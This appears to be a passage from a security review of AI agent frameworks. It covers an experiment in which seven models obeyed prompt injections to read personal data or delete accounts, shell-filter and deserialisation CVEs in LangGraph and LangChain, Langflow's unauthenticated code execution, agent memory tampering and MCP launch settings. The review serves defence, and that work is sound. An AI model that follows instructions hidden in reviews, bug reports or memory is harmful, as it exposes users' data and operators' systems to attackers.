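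In four scenarios, the attacker typed instructions into the chat to find out whether a service was running, read users' personal details, delete an account, or trigger a similar change that returned an empty reply. In the fifth, the attacker hid the instructions in a concert review, which the chatbot read when another visitor asked about the event. The researchers ran each scenario ten times on each of seven models in April 2026. When they repeated the tests with a stricter prompt that listed the permitted addresses and told the model to refuse all others, it blocked every direct attack.

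| Model | Direct attacks, ordinary prompt (of 40) | Hidden review, ordinary prompt (of 10) | Hidden review, stricter prompt (of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 40 | 6 | 10 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 37 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen3 Coder 480B | 36 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 17 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-oss 120B | 13 | 5 | 0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All models | 143 of 280 | 11 of 70 | 10 of 70 |

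The application was equally faulty in every row, so the differences come from the models. A developer who tested TicketOracle only with GPT-5.2 might have concluded that it was safe, then exposed the administrative service by switching to a cheaper model. The models also did not reliably refuse the more harmful requests. GPT-oss never disclosed the personal details, but it deleted the account in all ten trials.

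These counts are rough. The ten trials ran consecutively in one conversation, so each reply could influence the next, and ten successes out of ten are weaker evidence than they would be from separate conversations. Except in the empty-reply scenario, an attack counted as successful only if the chatbot also repeated the result to the user, so a request that went through without being mentioned would have counted as a failure. All seven models are at least several months old. The researchers made the application vulnerable on purpose, so the figures do not indicate how common such flaws are.

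Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian give most weight to Llama's result in the last column, where the stricter prompt seemed to make matters worse. That comparison is doubtful because they also added a false announcement to the hidden review, saying that the list of permitted addresses had grown, which may account for the increase. The result does show that a list that exists only in a prompt is weak, since a false announcement can lead the model to treat the list as changed. If the fetching tool's code had enforced the list, the announcement would have had no effect.

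### Shell tools

Many agents have a tool that runs operating system commands, and developers often try to make it safe with a filter that searches each command for dangerous text. A mid-2026 survey by the security company Adversa AI found such filters inadequate in 10 of 11 open-source agents, according to SC Media's *Shell injection flaw found in 10 of 11 open-source AI agents* (2026).

OffSeq's *CVE-2026-113663* (2026), an entry dated 5 November, describes such a defect in ag2, an open-source agent framework. The filter on the framework's shell component was incomplete, so an attacker could add commands. The entry rates the severity at 8.8, gives version 1.1.1 as the fix, and reports no known exploitation. It also lists the project's older autogen package as affected, with no fixed version.

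The entry has two weakness labels. CWE-78, operating system command injection, identifies the sink. CWE-184 identifies the defence that failed, which GCVE's *Incomplete List of Disallowed Inputs* defines as a protection mechanism that relies on an incomplete list of forbidden inputs. The two labels are more useful to a developer together, because CWE-78 alone would suggest that nobody had tried to filter the input. But neither label shows whether a model carries the attacker's text to the shell. The record for Amazon's Kiro Web used CWE-1427 to show this.

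In March 2026 the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), an American organisation that helps researchers and software makers handle vulnerabilities, described a similar filter in the MS-Agent framework. *MS-Agent does not properly sanitize commands sent to its shell tool* (2026) recommends replacing the filter with a strict list of permitted commands, and adding a sandbox and minimal privileges. CERT/CC had received no patch or statement from the framework's makers, so it also advised using MS-Agent only with trusted or checked content, which excludes much of what people want an agent to read.

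Another option is for the tool to start programs directly instead of through a shell. A shell gives special meaning to certain punctuation, which can turn one command into two. A program started directly receives its list of arguments as plain text. According to OSV, the developers of the network-ai package fixed their shell tool this way and also checked each command against a list of permitted ones. The same entry advises against permitting a general-purpose program, such as a language interpreter, to run with arbitrary arguments, because that would allow any code to run.

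### Checking arguments outside the model

Microsoft advises developers to treat the model's arguments like untrusted input to a web service. Ordinary code should check them before the tool runs.

Suppose the spreadsheet agent has a tool that saves a chart, with parameters for the chart's type, width and file name. The type should be one of a few allowed values, such as "bar" or "line". The width should be a whole number within a sensible range. The file name needs a maximum length, and the tool should resolve the full path and confirm that it is inside the session's folder. If the tool also records the chart in a database, it should pass the file name to the query as a separate value, so the database cannot execute it as part of the command.

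Other large providers give similar advice. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, tells developers to define a schema for every tool that formally describes the arguments it accepts, and to check each call before the tool runs and reject any that doesn't match. It recommends separate policy rules for limits that a schema cannot express. Google suggests setting some limits inside the tool itself, such as allowing queries only on particular tables.

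The application should set some parameters itself instead of letting the model choose them. The order chatbot needed an order number from the visitor, but it should have taken the customer's identity from the login session. A schema would have accepted every order number in that case, because they were all genuine. In TicketOracle, the model needed to name a concert, but the application could have worked out the web address. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian recommend this design.

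Checks can contain mistakes, so the tool should also have no more privileges than its job requires. According to Wiz, the Semantic Kernel flaw let an attacker write to any location that the agent's process could reach. The missing path check would have mattered much less if that process had been able to write to only one working folder. Running a shell tool under an account without access to passwords, or giving a database tool a read-only account, limits the damage in the same way.

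### When a valid argument does harm

A tool argument can pass every check and still do what an attacker wants. Microsoft gives the example of an agent that sorts bug reports for a software project and can read the project's files and post comments. An attacker submits a public bug report with a hidden instruction to open a file of secrets and post its contents as a reply. The file is in the project, and the comment goes to the right report, so both calls look normal. The developer can and should block access to that file, but cannot list every piece of private information that must stay out of a comment.

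In May, Microsoft (2026) announced FIDES, an experimental defense that tracks where data came from. Each item has one label for whether its source is trusted and another for how confidential it is. When the agent combines items, the result takes the more restrictive label of each kind. Developers specify what each sensitive tool may accept. In the example, the comment tool accepts only public data, so once the agent has read a private file, the framework blocks the comment or asks a person to approve it. Once the agent has read text from an untrusted source, the framework can also block tools that change files. It applies these rules even if the model tries to follow the hidden instruction.

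This resembles NVIDIA's rule that a call should have only the privileges of the least trusted contributor to the prompt, and it has a similar drawback. Microsoft acknowledges that after the agent reads one untrusted bug report, everything else in that run counts as untrusted unless the developer removes the report. If a stranger reports a real spelling mistake, the agent cannot correct it without approval.

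FIDES also depends on accurate labels. By default, it cautiously treats the output of an unlabelled tool as untrusted, but it also treats that output as public. If a developer forgets to label a tool that reads private files, the files' contents could therefore pass the confidentiality check and end up in a public comment.

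## LangGraph: loading saved agent state

An agent that works for hours, or resumes a task the next day, has to save its progress and load it later. Loading can run code if the saved data contains the name of a function to call. *From SQLi to RCE* (Porat, 2026), from the security group Check Point Research, describes how an outsider could use this to run commands on a server that hosted agents built on LangGraph. LangGraph is an open-source framework from the makers of LangChain for agents that save their progress, and it has more than 50 million downloads a month. Unlike the Semantic Kernel attacks, in which the model had to pass on the attacker's text, the LangGraph attack needs no action by a model.

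### What an agent saves

The spreadsheet agent's state includes the conversation so far, the results from its tools and the next step. Saving this state protects the work if the program crashes halfway through a long analysis. It also lets the agent wait for a person's approval, or lets the shop manager carry on the next morning. LangGraph saves a copy of the state, called a checkpoint, at each step. A component called a checkpointer does this, usually keeping the checkpoints in a database.

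The checkpointer saves the agent's objects, such as chat messages, by serialising them, and rebuilds them on loading. Some serialisation formats, including pickle, store the name of a class or function with the data, and the loader finds that class or function and calls it.

By default, LangGraph uses MessagePack (msgpack), a compact binary format. Msgpack and JSON are safer than pickle on their own because they mainly hold plain values such as text, numbers and lists. But LangGraph's developers extended both to store Python objects, and both extensions led to vulnerabilities. State that a framework saves as JSON is therefore not necessarily safe to load.

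### A forged record in the search results

An application built on LangGraph can list an agent's earlier checkpoints by calling `get_state_history()`. Each checkpoint has labels, such as a user name or step number, and the caller can supply a filter to narrow the list. A normal request has four steps.

1. The application receives a filter, such as one asking for checkpoints whose user is Alice.
2. The checkpointer turns the filter into an SQL query.
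3. The database returns the matching records.
4. The loader rebuilds the saved objects in each record.

The first flaw, CVE-2025-67644, was in the second step. It affected the checkpointer for SQLite, a small database that keeps its data in a single file. The checkpointer safely passed the value "Alice" to the database separately from the query, but it pasted the label's name into the query's text without checking it. GitHub's *LangGraph's SQLite is vulnerable to SQL injection via metadata filter key* (2025) attributes the flaw to this missing check. An attacker who could choose the label could change the query and read checkpoints that the filter should have excluded.

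Porat found that the attacker could also make the query return an extra, invented record. This record existed only in the query's results, but LangGraph passed it to the loader like a real checkpoint.

The loader had its own flaw, CVE-2026-28277, in the extension LangGraph's developers had added to msgpack for Python objects. The extension read a function name and an argument from the record, then called the function without checking whether a checkpoint should use it. With a forged record, an attacker could run any command that the application's account could run.

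This resembles second-order injection, except that the database doesn't need to store the attacker's data before passing it on to the sink.

### Which deployments were exposed

The chain worked only if a developer ran LangGraph with the SQLite checkpointer on their own server, offered the history function to users, and let those users choose the labels in a filter as well as the values. The download figure is therefore a poor estimate of how many servers an attacker could have reached. LangChain's hosted service was not vulnerable. According to Porat, it uses PostgreSQL rather than SQLite, and according to GitHub, customers cannot configure their own checkpointers there.

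LangGraph's maintainers suggest in the SQLite advisory that the injection may not give an attacker new privileges, since users who can choose labels probably already have permission to query the checkpoint database. They concede that it could bypass filters that keep customers' data apart. Their argument is weaker when an attacker can use the injection to reach the loader, because permission to read records does not include permission to run programs on the server.

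The maintainers also played down the loader's flaw. In GitHub's *LangGraph checkpoint loading has unsafe msgpack deserialization* (2026), published in March, they describe it as a risk that arises only after another serious breach, because the attacker must first be able to change stored checkpoints. They say that they know of no practical way to exploit it in existing deployments. Porat's attack, however, did not require changing stored checkpoints. The accounts differ partly because the SQLite fix, which Porat agrees blocks the attack, had been available for three months when the advisory appeared. But operators who had not installed the fix were still exposed. The advisory's condition is also too narrow, because an attacker needs to control only the data that reaches the loader, and there may be other ways to do that without changing stored checkpoints.

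Together, the two flaws let an outsider run code, but GitHub rates their severity separately. It gives the SQL injection 7.3, based mostly on the data an attacker could read, and rates the loading flaw as moderate because it assumes the attacker already has high privileges. An operator who reads each advisory on its own could reasonably postpone both updates.

### What the patches changed

Porat reported the flaws on 19 November 2025. LangChain fixed the SQL injection on 10 December, in version 3.0.1 of the SQLite package. It also changed how the package handles whole numbers, such as the maximum number of results, which had gone into the query's text in the same way. Python does not enforce declared types, so an attacker might have been able to supply text where the developer expected a number.

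The same kind of mistake had appeared a few weeks earlier in LangGraph's SQLite store, which is separate from the checkpointer. GitLab's *CVE-2025-64104* (2025), dated 29 October, describes it as SQL injection. A third flaw, CVE-2026-27022, affected the checkpointer for Redis, another database. Porat groups it with the SQL injections, but GitLab's *CVE-2026-27022* (2026) describes it more precisely as an injection into Redis's own search language. The checkpointer, a JavaScript package, inserted both labels and values directly into the query. CVE's *RediSearch Query Injection in @langchain/langgraph-checkpoint-redis* (2026) gives the flaw a score of 6.5, which reflects only a loss of confidentiality, and Porat does not connect it to code execution. Version 1.0.2 fixed it.

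LangGraph 1.0.10, released on 5 March 2026, added a list of types that the loader is permitted to rebuild, including dates, decimal numbers and some of LangGraph's own objects. In strict mode, the loader rebuilds only types on the list. When a developer builds an agent in this mode, LangGraph adds the types declared in the agent's design to the list, so the developer doesn't have to add them by hand.

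However, strict mode is off by default. According to GitHub, the updated loader without strict mode still accepts every type and only logs a warning for unfamiliar ones. Upgrading alone therefore leaves most of the original risk if a forged record reaches the loader. The advisory recommends turning on strict mode with `LANGGRAPH_STRICT_MSGPACK`. Even then, some checkpointers do not support the list, and a developer's own loading code can bypass it.

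### Hostile data that the application saves itself

An attacker could exploit an earlier LangGraph flaw, CVE-2025-64439, without access to the database or its queries. Before version 3.0 of the checkpoint package, LangGraph saved data as JSON when it could not save it as msgpack. The JSON loader could call a function named in the data. If an application saved an attacker's input as JSON in an agent's state, the attacker's code could run when the application next loaded that state.

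GitHub's *LangGraph Checkpoint affected by RCE in "json" mode of JsonPlusSerializer* (2025) demonstrates an attack in which an application saves hostile data from ordinary input and the next request triggers it. The demonstration contains no language model, but in a working agent the data could presumably also come from a tool's result or a structured answer from the model. Version 3.0 of LangGraph Checkpoint added a list of permitted types for JSON and deprecated saving in that format.

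The JSON loader needed another fix in June 2026. The new flaw, CVE-2026-48775, affected versions up to 4.1.0, according to CVE's *LangGraph Checkpoint* (2026). This time an attacker would have had to alter the stored checkpoints. LangGraph had not needed the unsafe feature for new checkpoints since it moved to msgpack, according to the maintainers in PyPA's *LangGraph Checkpoint* (2026). The loader had kept the feature for old checkpoints, so changing the format for new ones had not made loading safe. After the fix, some checkpoints from before October 2025 load as plain data instead of the original objects, so an application that relies on them may need changes.

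### LangChain's reserved marker

LangChain's core library had a related flaw, CVE-2025-68664, which an attacker could often exploit through the model. LangChain marks its own saved objects with a reserved key, `lc`. If outside data contains the same key, the saving function should mark it as plain data. Two saving functions did not, so LangChain loaded the outside data as if it were one of its own objects.

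According to Cyata (2025), the security company where Porat worked before Check Point acquired it, the mistake was hard to find because the missing check was in the saving code. Porat had been studying the loading code, where the damage occurs. The mistake had gone unnoticed for two and a half years.

Besides the text that a user sees, a model's response has fields for extra arguments and details about the response, and prompt injection can influence their contents. LangChain saved and reloaded these fields during ordinary operations, such as streaming an answer piece by piece. GitHub's *LangChain serialization injection vulnerability enables secret extraction in dumps/loads APIs* (2025) calls this the most common attack route. A hostile web page could lead the model to include the marker in its response, and LangChain would later load that response as a trusted object. The advisory lists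 12 ways of using LangChain that could expose an application. Some, such as loading untrusted documents or cached results, do not need a model to act during the attack.

By default, the loader could replace a marked item with the value of an environment variable, a setting on the server where developers often keep passwords and access keys. An attacker who could see the loaded data might then read the secret. Cyata also found a permitted type of object that contacted a web address when LangChain created it. The attacker could choose the address and have the secret included in the request, and so steal it without seeing the agent's answers.

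The loader could create only objects from LangChain's own packages, which made code execution harder than in LangGraph. Cyata found no way to run code through loading alone, but code could run if an application later used a loaded text template. The flaw scored 9.3, well above either part of the LangGraph chain. An attacker could reach it over the network without logging in, and the stolen keys might give access to other systems.

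LangChain fixed the saving functions in versions 1.2.5 and 0.3.81 of the core library. By default, the loader now also accepts a narrower list of types, no longer reads secrets from the environment, and blocks a kind of template that can run code. In May 2026, GitLab's *CVE-2026-44843* (2026) reported that some older parts of LangChain still let the loader create any trusted LangChain object, which was more than they needed.

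### Microsoft Agent Framework

Check Point also found unsafe deserialisation in Microsoft Agent Framework, but less evidence is public. Shahar Tal, who worked with Porat on the research, says in the Nexus Podcast episode *Check Point's Shahar Tal on Exploiting AI Agent Frameworks* that the flaw affected a version from before the framework's general release. He says Microsoft responded by reworking the framework's entire approach to serialisation.

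According to Callahan (2026), in *Check Point Finds 11 Flaws Across Every Major Agent Framework*, one user plants data in a checkpoint through prompt injection, and the data runs as code when a later user rewinds a session to an earlier point. Callahan's account is second-hand and draws on coverage in The Register. Callahan also reports that the finding has no CVE number, so the details can't be checked against a CVE record.

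Microsoft (2026) announced in its release notes on 9 April that version 1.0.1 of the Python package restricts what the framework can load from checkpoint files, though it is unclear whether Check Point's finding prompted the change. By default, the framework loads only a set of safe Python types and its own types. A developer who saves any other type must list it, or loading fails with an error. This default is stricter than LangGraph's, and an application with unlisted types may stop working after the upgrade.

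### Whether a model plants the data

The cases differ in how the hostile data reaches the loader or the query.

| Flaw | Source of the hostile data | Is a model needed? | Main effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph chain (CVE-2025-67644 and CVE-2026-28277) | A search filter | No | Code execution |
| LangGraph for Redis (CVE-2026-27022) | A search filter | No | Access to restricted records |
| LangGraph JSON loading (CVE-2025-64439) | Any outside data the agent saves | No, but a model could supply it | Code execution |
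| LangGraph JSON loading (CVE-2026-48775) | An altered checkpoint | No | Code execution |
| LangChain core (CVE-2025-68664) | Often a model's response | Only on some routes | Stolen secrets |
| Microsoft Agent Framework | Prompt injection, in Callahan's account | Apparently | Code execution |
| Transformers model files (CVE-2024-11394) | A downloaded file | No | Code execution |

The last row concerns the files developers use to distribute language models and other machine learning models. These files mostly contain numbers called weights, but some formats can also store objects for the loader to rebuild. Hugging Face's Transformers, a widely used library for running models, did not properly validate the data in certain model files. An attacker could exploit this flaw, CVE-2024-11394, by persuading someone to load a malicious file. The attacker's code would run during loading, before the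 model produced any output.

GitHub correctly labels CVE-2026-28277, CVE-2025-64439 and CVE-2025-68664 as CWE-502, unsafe deserialisation, but the label does not specify whether the hostile data comes from the database, the user's input or the model's responses. A team that checked only user input for CVE-2025-68664 would miss the most common route of attack.

### Making saved state safe to load

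The most dependable remedy is to save only plain data and have the application's own code build the objects. The spreadsheet agent could save the text of each message, the chart settings and the name of the sales file. On loading, it would put these values into a few types the developer had fixed in advance, so an attacker who altered the record could not choose a function to call. The safetensors format does this for model files by storing only arrays of numbers and a description of them.

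This takes more work when an agent's state contains many kinds of object, which is probably why frameworks add shortcuts to formats like JSON. It also does not stop an attacker from changing the content of the state. Loading a false message inserted into the saved conversation runs no code, but the model may later follow the instructions in it.

A list of permitted types is more convenient, because the loader can still rebuild objects automatically. Like Semantic Kernel's new validator, it is better than a list of forbidden items. Its safety depends on how short the list is and what the listed types do when the loader creates them. The type in Cyata's example was on LangChain's list, and creating it sent a secret to an outside server. A useful test for each type is whether creating it with values chosen by an attacker could open a file, contact a network or run a template. The loader also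 has to refuse types that are not on the list, rather than only log a warning.

Integrity checks instead test whether the application saved the record. The application can sign each checkpoint with a secret key and refuse to load any whose signature does not match. This would have stopped Porat's forged record, because the attacker did not have the key. GitHub's advice to restrict write access to the checkpoint store is sensible, but it would not have stopped that attack, which wrote nothing to the store.

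A valid signature does not prove that the saved data is harmless. In CVE-2025-64439 and CVE-2025-68664, the application itself saved the attacker's data, so it would also have signed that data. The signature should cover the user and session as well as the data, or an attacker might copy a genuine checkpoint into someone else's session. The signing key must be kept outside the database, because otherwise anyone who could change the records could also sign them.

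Some applications can avoid stored state by keeping everything in memory, though an agent that has to survive a restart cannot. Microsoft offers a checkpoint store that exists only in the program's memory and recommends it for tests, demonstrations and short tasks. The ag2 framework, which had the incomplete shell filter, could keep a cache of temporary data on disk. A library loaded the cache with pickle, so anyone able to change the files could run code. Aikido's *ag2 is vulnerable to Insecure Deserialization* (2026) reports that version 0.12.0 made this library optional and keeps the cache in memory when the library is absent.

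Giving each user a separate database limits who can read or plant a checkpoint. A manipulated filter would then find only the attacker's own records. A shared database with a user name added to each filter is weaker, because the LangGraph injections could bypass that kind of filter. The application should choose the database based on the login session, without letting the user or the model name it. If Callahan's account of the Microsoft flaw is right, separate databases would also have kept one user's planted data out of another user's session.

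A user can still attack the server by putting malicious data in their own checkpoint. If one server process loads everybody's state, code from that checkpoint runs with access to everything the process can reach, including other users' databases. Preventing this requires a loader that cannot run code, or a separate sandbox for each user that contains no other user's passwords or files.

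## Langflow: running code for users who have not logged in

Langflow is an open-source tool for building agents, and many versions of its server ran Python code for anyone who could send it a network request. This is an LLM-ecosystem vulnerability, meaning a flaw in model-related software that an attacker can exploit without any action by a model. The LangGraph attack required an unusual set-up, but some of Langflow's flaws affected default installations, and attackers have exploited at least 13 of them.

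Langflow users build a workflow, or flow, on screen by connecting components such as a model, a document search and a database. They can also write their own components in Python. The component editor's validator can run this code on the server while checking it. As with LangChain's maths chain, this is dangerous when a stranger supplies the code, so the server has to verify who sent the code before validating it.

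### One validator, four CVE numbers

Langflow versions before 1.3.0 ran code without checking that the user had logged in. NVD's *CVE-2025-3248 Detail*, published on 7 April 2025, lists the weaknesses as missing authentication (CWE-306) and code injection (CWE-94). On 5 May, CISA added the flaw to its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue, which lists flaws that it has evidence of attackers using, and gave US federal agencies until 26 May to deal with it.

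CISA called the flaw a "missing authentication vulnerability", which is a more useful description for a developer than "code injection" (CWE-94). Langflow's custom components are supposed to accept arbitrary Python, so a developer who saw only the CWE-94 label might waste time trying to filter out dangerous code.

Version 1.3.0 put the validator behind a login, but in July 2025 Zero Day Initiative reported to Langflow that users who had not logged in could still run code through it in version 1.4.2. Zero Day Initiative's *(0Day) Langflow code Code Injection Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2026) describes this flaw, CVE-2026-0768, in which the code ran as root, the account with full control of the machine. A related flaw, CVE-2026-0770, involved another value that callers could send to the validator. Zero Day Initiative asked Langflow about a fix in September and October, gave notice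 in December, and published both flaws on 9 January 2026 without a patch. Its only advice was to restrict access to the product.

The record for CVE-2026-0768, reproduced by GCVE (2026), lists only the code injection label and version 1.4.2, so an operator running a later version could easily have concluded that the flaw did not apply. But in July 2026 IBM, which now owns Langflow, disclosed another flaw in the validator, CVE-2026-8481, as part of an attack that worked on every version from 1.0.0 to 1.10.0.

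### A login that admitted everyone

Strangers could still reach the validator after Langflow put it behind a login, probably because of a default setting called auto-login. With auto-login on, the server treats every visitor as an administrator without asking for a password. This is convenient for someone trying the program on a laptop, but on a public server it lets anyone bypass the login requirement.

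IBM's *Security Bulletin* (2026) of 2 July describes the result as a separate vulnerability, CVE-2026-9103, with a score of 9.8. Anyone who could reach the server could obtain an administrator's access token that lasted 365 days. According to Field Effect's *Langflow vulnerability chain under active exploitation* (2026), an attacker could use this access to submit code to the validator. The combined attack has its own number, CVE-2026-9198. Version 1.10.1 was supposed to fix it.

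That fix was incomplete. *MCP as the New Attack Surface* (Trent, 2026) reports that Langflow had shortened the token's life but still gave one to anyone who asked. IBM disclosed the remaining problem on 28 October as CVE-2026-93680, along with another flaw that let strangers run code, CVE-2026-110186. Both scored 9.8 and affected every version from 1.0.0 to 1.12.8. KIberblick's *Langflow* (2026) found no reports of attacks using either flaw by 3 November.

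Version 1.13.0, released on 22 October, changed the default so that the official packages require a password, according to Langflow's release notes. The change came roughly 18 months after CISA listed the first missing-login vulnerability as exploited.

Another flaw, CVE-2026-33017, affected flows that Langflow developers publish for visitors to use without an account. The server accepted a replacement definition of the flow from the visitor and ran any code in it. MITRE distinguishes this from CVE-2025-3248 because the function was public by design. Requiring a login would have defeated its purpose, so the server instead needed to run its stored copy of the flow and ignore any definition that a visitor sent.

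The table covers the main flaws up to CVE-2026-0768, in the order trackers listed them as exploited. Most of the dates come from VulnCheck, a company that monitors attacks. *Same Target, Different Playbooks*, by VulnCheck researchers Reiter, Menjivar and Garrity, lists 12 exploited Langflow flaws. CVE-2026-0768 is not among them, and its date comes from GCVE.

| Flaw | Missing control | Severity | Made public | Fixed in | Listed as exploited | Listed by CISA |
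|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-3248 | Login for the validator | 9.8 | 7 April 2025 | 1.3.0 | 12 April 2025 | 5 May 2025 |
| CVE-2025-34291 | Check on which website sent a request | 9.4 | December 2025 | December 2025 update | 23 January 2026 | 21 May 2026 |
| CVE-2026-0770 | Limit on what a caller can supply to the validator | 9.8 | 9 January 2026 | Disputed | 14 February 2026 | 21 July 2026 |
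| CVE-2026-33017 | Refusal of code from anonymous visitors | 9.3 | March 2026 | 1.9.0 | 19 March 2026 | 25 March 2026 |
| CVE-2026-9198 | Real login for administrators | 9.8 | 2 July 2026 | 1.10.1, incompletely | 4 August 2026 | 4 August 2026 |
| CVE-2026-0768 | Control over who can run code through the validator | 9.8 | 9 January 2026 | Unconfirmed | 29 August 2026 | Not by 1 September 2026 |

Operators could not always tell whether a patch existed. On 24 July, Singapore's Cyber Security Agency announced in *Critical Vulnerability in Langflow* (2026) that updates were available for CVE-2026-0770. Three days later, AhnLab's *Langflow Product Security Update Advisory (CVE-2026-0770)* reported that there was still no patch. Holm Security's *Cybercriminals are hijacking Langflow servers for cloud keys* reports that Langflow strengthened the validation of custom components on 1 September, in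 versions 1.11.6 and 1.12.0, but had not confirmed that this fixed CVE-2026-0768.

### What an intruder finds on the server

A missing login is an ordinary defect, but an agent platform often has access to many other systems. Field Effect lists credentials, application secrets, databases, cloud services and the workflows themselves. If the shop manager's spreadsheet agent ran on Langflow, an intruder could take the password to the sales database and the key used to bill the shop for the model. They could also edit the flow so that the agent gave the manager false figures or sent a copy of each file elsewhere.

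The attackers observed so far have mostly wanted credentials. SecurityWeek's *Hackers Start Exploiting Critical Langflow Vulnerability*, published on 1 September 2026, reports that attackers using CVE-2026-0768 looked for secret keys, environment variables and remote login details.

An agent's memory is a less familiar target. Ruflo, formerly called Claude Flow, is an open-source platform that coordinates groups of agents for the coding tools Codex and Claude Code. Noma Security found that anyone could run code on a Ruflo installation without logging in. The flaw, CVE-2026-59726, has the maximum severity score of 10. SC Media's *Maximum severity vulnerability in Ruflo AI platform allows memory tampering* (2026) reports that an attacker could read users' conversations, take the keys for model providers, and alter what the agents remembered. Noma disclosed the flaw on 30 June, and within 24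 hours Ruflo's developers released a fix that made a locked-down configuration the default.

The patch fixes the vulnerability, but if an attacker has already stored a false instruction in the agents' memory, the agents may follow it long after the upgrade. Operators therefore also have to check the memory for tampering, replace the keys and rebuild the containers from a clean image. Rebuilding alone may not remove the instruction if the platform stores the memory outside the container.

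Older kinds of damage also outlast patches, although SC Media calls this a new class of risk. Another exploited Langflow flaw, CVE-2026-33497, let a stranger read files on the server, including the secret key that signs login tokens. An attacker who copied the key could keep forging logins after an upgrade, so CrowdSec's *CVE-2026-33497* (2026) tells operators to replace it. Finding one false sentence among thousands of an agent's memories is much harder than replacing a key, especially if the sentence reads like something a user might have said.

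### Servers that only the developer can reach

Taking a server off the public internet blocks most of these attacks, but a web browser on the same machine can give attackers another way in. Ray, an open-source framework for spreading Python and machine learning work across many computers, had a flaw of this kind, CVE-2025-62593. Ray was designed to reject requests from browsers, but its check did not reliably recognise Firefox or Safari. A developer who visited a malicious website or saw a compromised advertisement could unknowingly let an attacker run commands through Ray on her machine.

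The flaw in Ray became public in November 2025 with a severity score of 9.4, and version 2.52.0 fixes it. By August 2026, CISA had evidence of exploitation and gave federal agencies three days to act, according to SC Media's *Critical vulnerability in Ray framework allows remote code execution* (2026). Ray is general computing software, and many of its users never build an agent.

Paperclip, a platform for running groups of agents, similarly treated every request in its local mode as coming from an administrator. *Paperclip AI Flaws Let Unauthenticated Attackers Run Commands* (Mascellino, 2026) describes how a web page could exploit this. Paperclip's other mode required an account, but anyone could register one. Because the server did not properly check what each account was allowed to do, new users could approve their own requests for a powerful access key and use it to import an agent configured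 to run a command on the server.

### Why prompt injection defences would not have helped

Langflow's validator receives code directly from the network and passes it to Python, so the attack would work even on a server with no model connected. Prompt filters, a more cautious model, and user approval of tool calls would not stop it, because the attacker's code reaches Python without a prompt, a model's response, or a tool call.

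A working login would have stopped strangers from using the validator. If Langflow had run the submitted code in a sandbox, under an account with few rights, a successful attacker would have gained much less. According to Holm Security, version 1.12.0 added an optional sandbox for components that run code. These measures also limit the harm when a model writes malicious code, so an operator can use them against both threats.

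IBM's October bulletin included one flaw that could involve a model, CVE-2026-110193, which scored 8.8. A user with few privileges could get Langflow's built-in assistant, which writes components, to produce code containing operating system commands. Trent attributes the flaw to gaps in the scanner, a piece of conventional software that checks the assistant's code.

### What the record of attacks can show

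VulnCheck set up real, deliberately vulnerable Langflow servers as decoys and recorded what attackers did to them. Reiter and colleagues counted more than 15,000 successful attacks using three flaws.

Reiter and colleagues describe two attackers in detail. One used a path traversal flaw in file uploads (CVE-2026-5027) to enter a decoy eight days after VulnCheck set it up, then installed remote access software and ran a program that collected credentials. The other first entered in April 2026 through CVE-2025-3248, a year after that flaw was fixed, and later mined cryptocurrency, turned off the machine's audit log and began looking for further targets. Reiter and colleagues consider both attackers financially motivated. They do not report either one tampering with an agent's memory or answers, so the evidence for that danger still comes more from Noma's research than from observed attacks.

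This is good evidence that the flaws work outside a laboratory and that criminals look for them. It is much weaker evidence of how many organisations have been broken into, because one attacker can make thousands of attempts and a decoy holds nobody's business data. CrowdSec saw 275 internet addresses send requests matching CVE-2026-33497 in the last two weeks of August, but one person can use many addresses, and researchers also scan for vulnerable servers.

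Counts of exposed servers are hard to interpret too. Censys, a company that scans the internet, counted 7,000 publicly reachable Langflow servers, according to The Stack. VulnCheck found only hundreds that were active and vulnerable. The Censys figure is for exposed servers, some of which may be patched or have a working login.

The dates in the table show when someone noticed an attack, which may be well after the first one. VulnCheck listed CVE-2026-0770 as exploited five months before CISA did. CrowdSec began looking for CVE-2026-33497 only on 3 August and first saw it exploited on 19 August, eight days after VulnCheck had listed the flaw. A CISA listing contains little detail. Field Effect notes that neither CISA nor IBM identified who was exploiting CVE-2026-9198 or described the attacks.

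Forecasts of exploitation can also lag behind attacks. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System estimates the chance that attackers will use a flaw in the next 30 days. GCVE's copy of the record for CVE-2026-0768 shows an estimate of about 2 per cent on 2 September, four days after the same database recorded successful exploitation.

All of these methods detect attacks on servers that anyone can reach more easily than attacks through a model. A company can put a vulnerable Langflow server online, wait, and recognise a hostile request by the function it calls. To observe an attack through a model, it would need a working agent that reads outside text, and an attacker willing to put an instruction where that agent would find it. The instruction might look like any other sentence in an email, and the resulting tool call might look like something the user had asked for. If an agent sends a private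 file to a stranger, the company's logs may contain only a valid request to send a file. The large number of recorded attacks on Langflow therefore does not show that attacks through models are rare.

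## Model Context Protocol: settings that start programs

Many agents can be attacked through a single entry in their settings. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), created by Anthropic, is an open standard for connecting agents to tool servers. When a tool server runs on the agent's own machine, the agent usually has to start it by running a program specified in the settings. Anyone who can write those settings can therefore choose what runs on the machine.

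### From a settings entry to a running program

An MCP server offers tools to agents. If it runs on another computer, the agent reaches it over the network, and the settings need only a web address. The settings for a local server need more than an address. Suppose the shop manager's spreadsheet agent gets its exchange rates from a local server.

1. The developer adds an entry to the agent's settings with the name of a program, a list of arguments and sometimes some environment variables.
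2. The agent reads the entry and launches that program, normally with the agent's own rights.
3. The two programs exchange messages through standard input and output, the text channels that an operating system gives every program. In MCP this arrangement has the name "stdio transport".
4. The agent asks the server which tools it offers and puts their descriptions in the prompt.

The agent launches the program without first checking that it is an MCP server. If it is not, the third step fails with an error, but the program has already run. A security blog post, flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report*, criticises this order as executing first and validating second. Reversing it would be difficult because an agent can exchange messages only with a running program. A hostile program could also follow the protocol perfectly, so protecting the machine depends on controlling who writes the entry.

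The first three steps don't involve a model, but a model can still cause the launch if it has a tool that edits the settings, as some coding agents do.

### Two flaws published on 15 April 2026

LangChain-ChatChat is an open-source chatbot framework, separate from LangChain. In version 0.3.1, anyone who could reach its page for managing MCP servers could add a local server and choose both the program and its arguments. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-30617* (2026), an entry from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, explains that the attacker's program ran the next time an agent with MCP enabled did some work. An ordinary user's question might therefore start the program, but the attacker did not have to influence any model.

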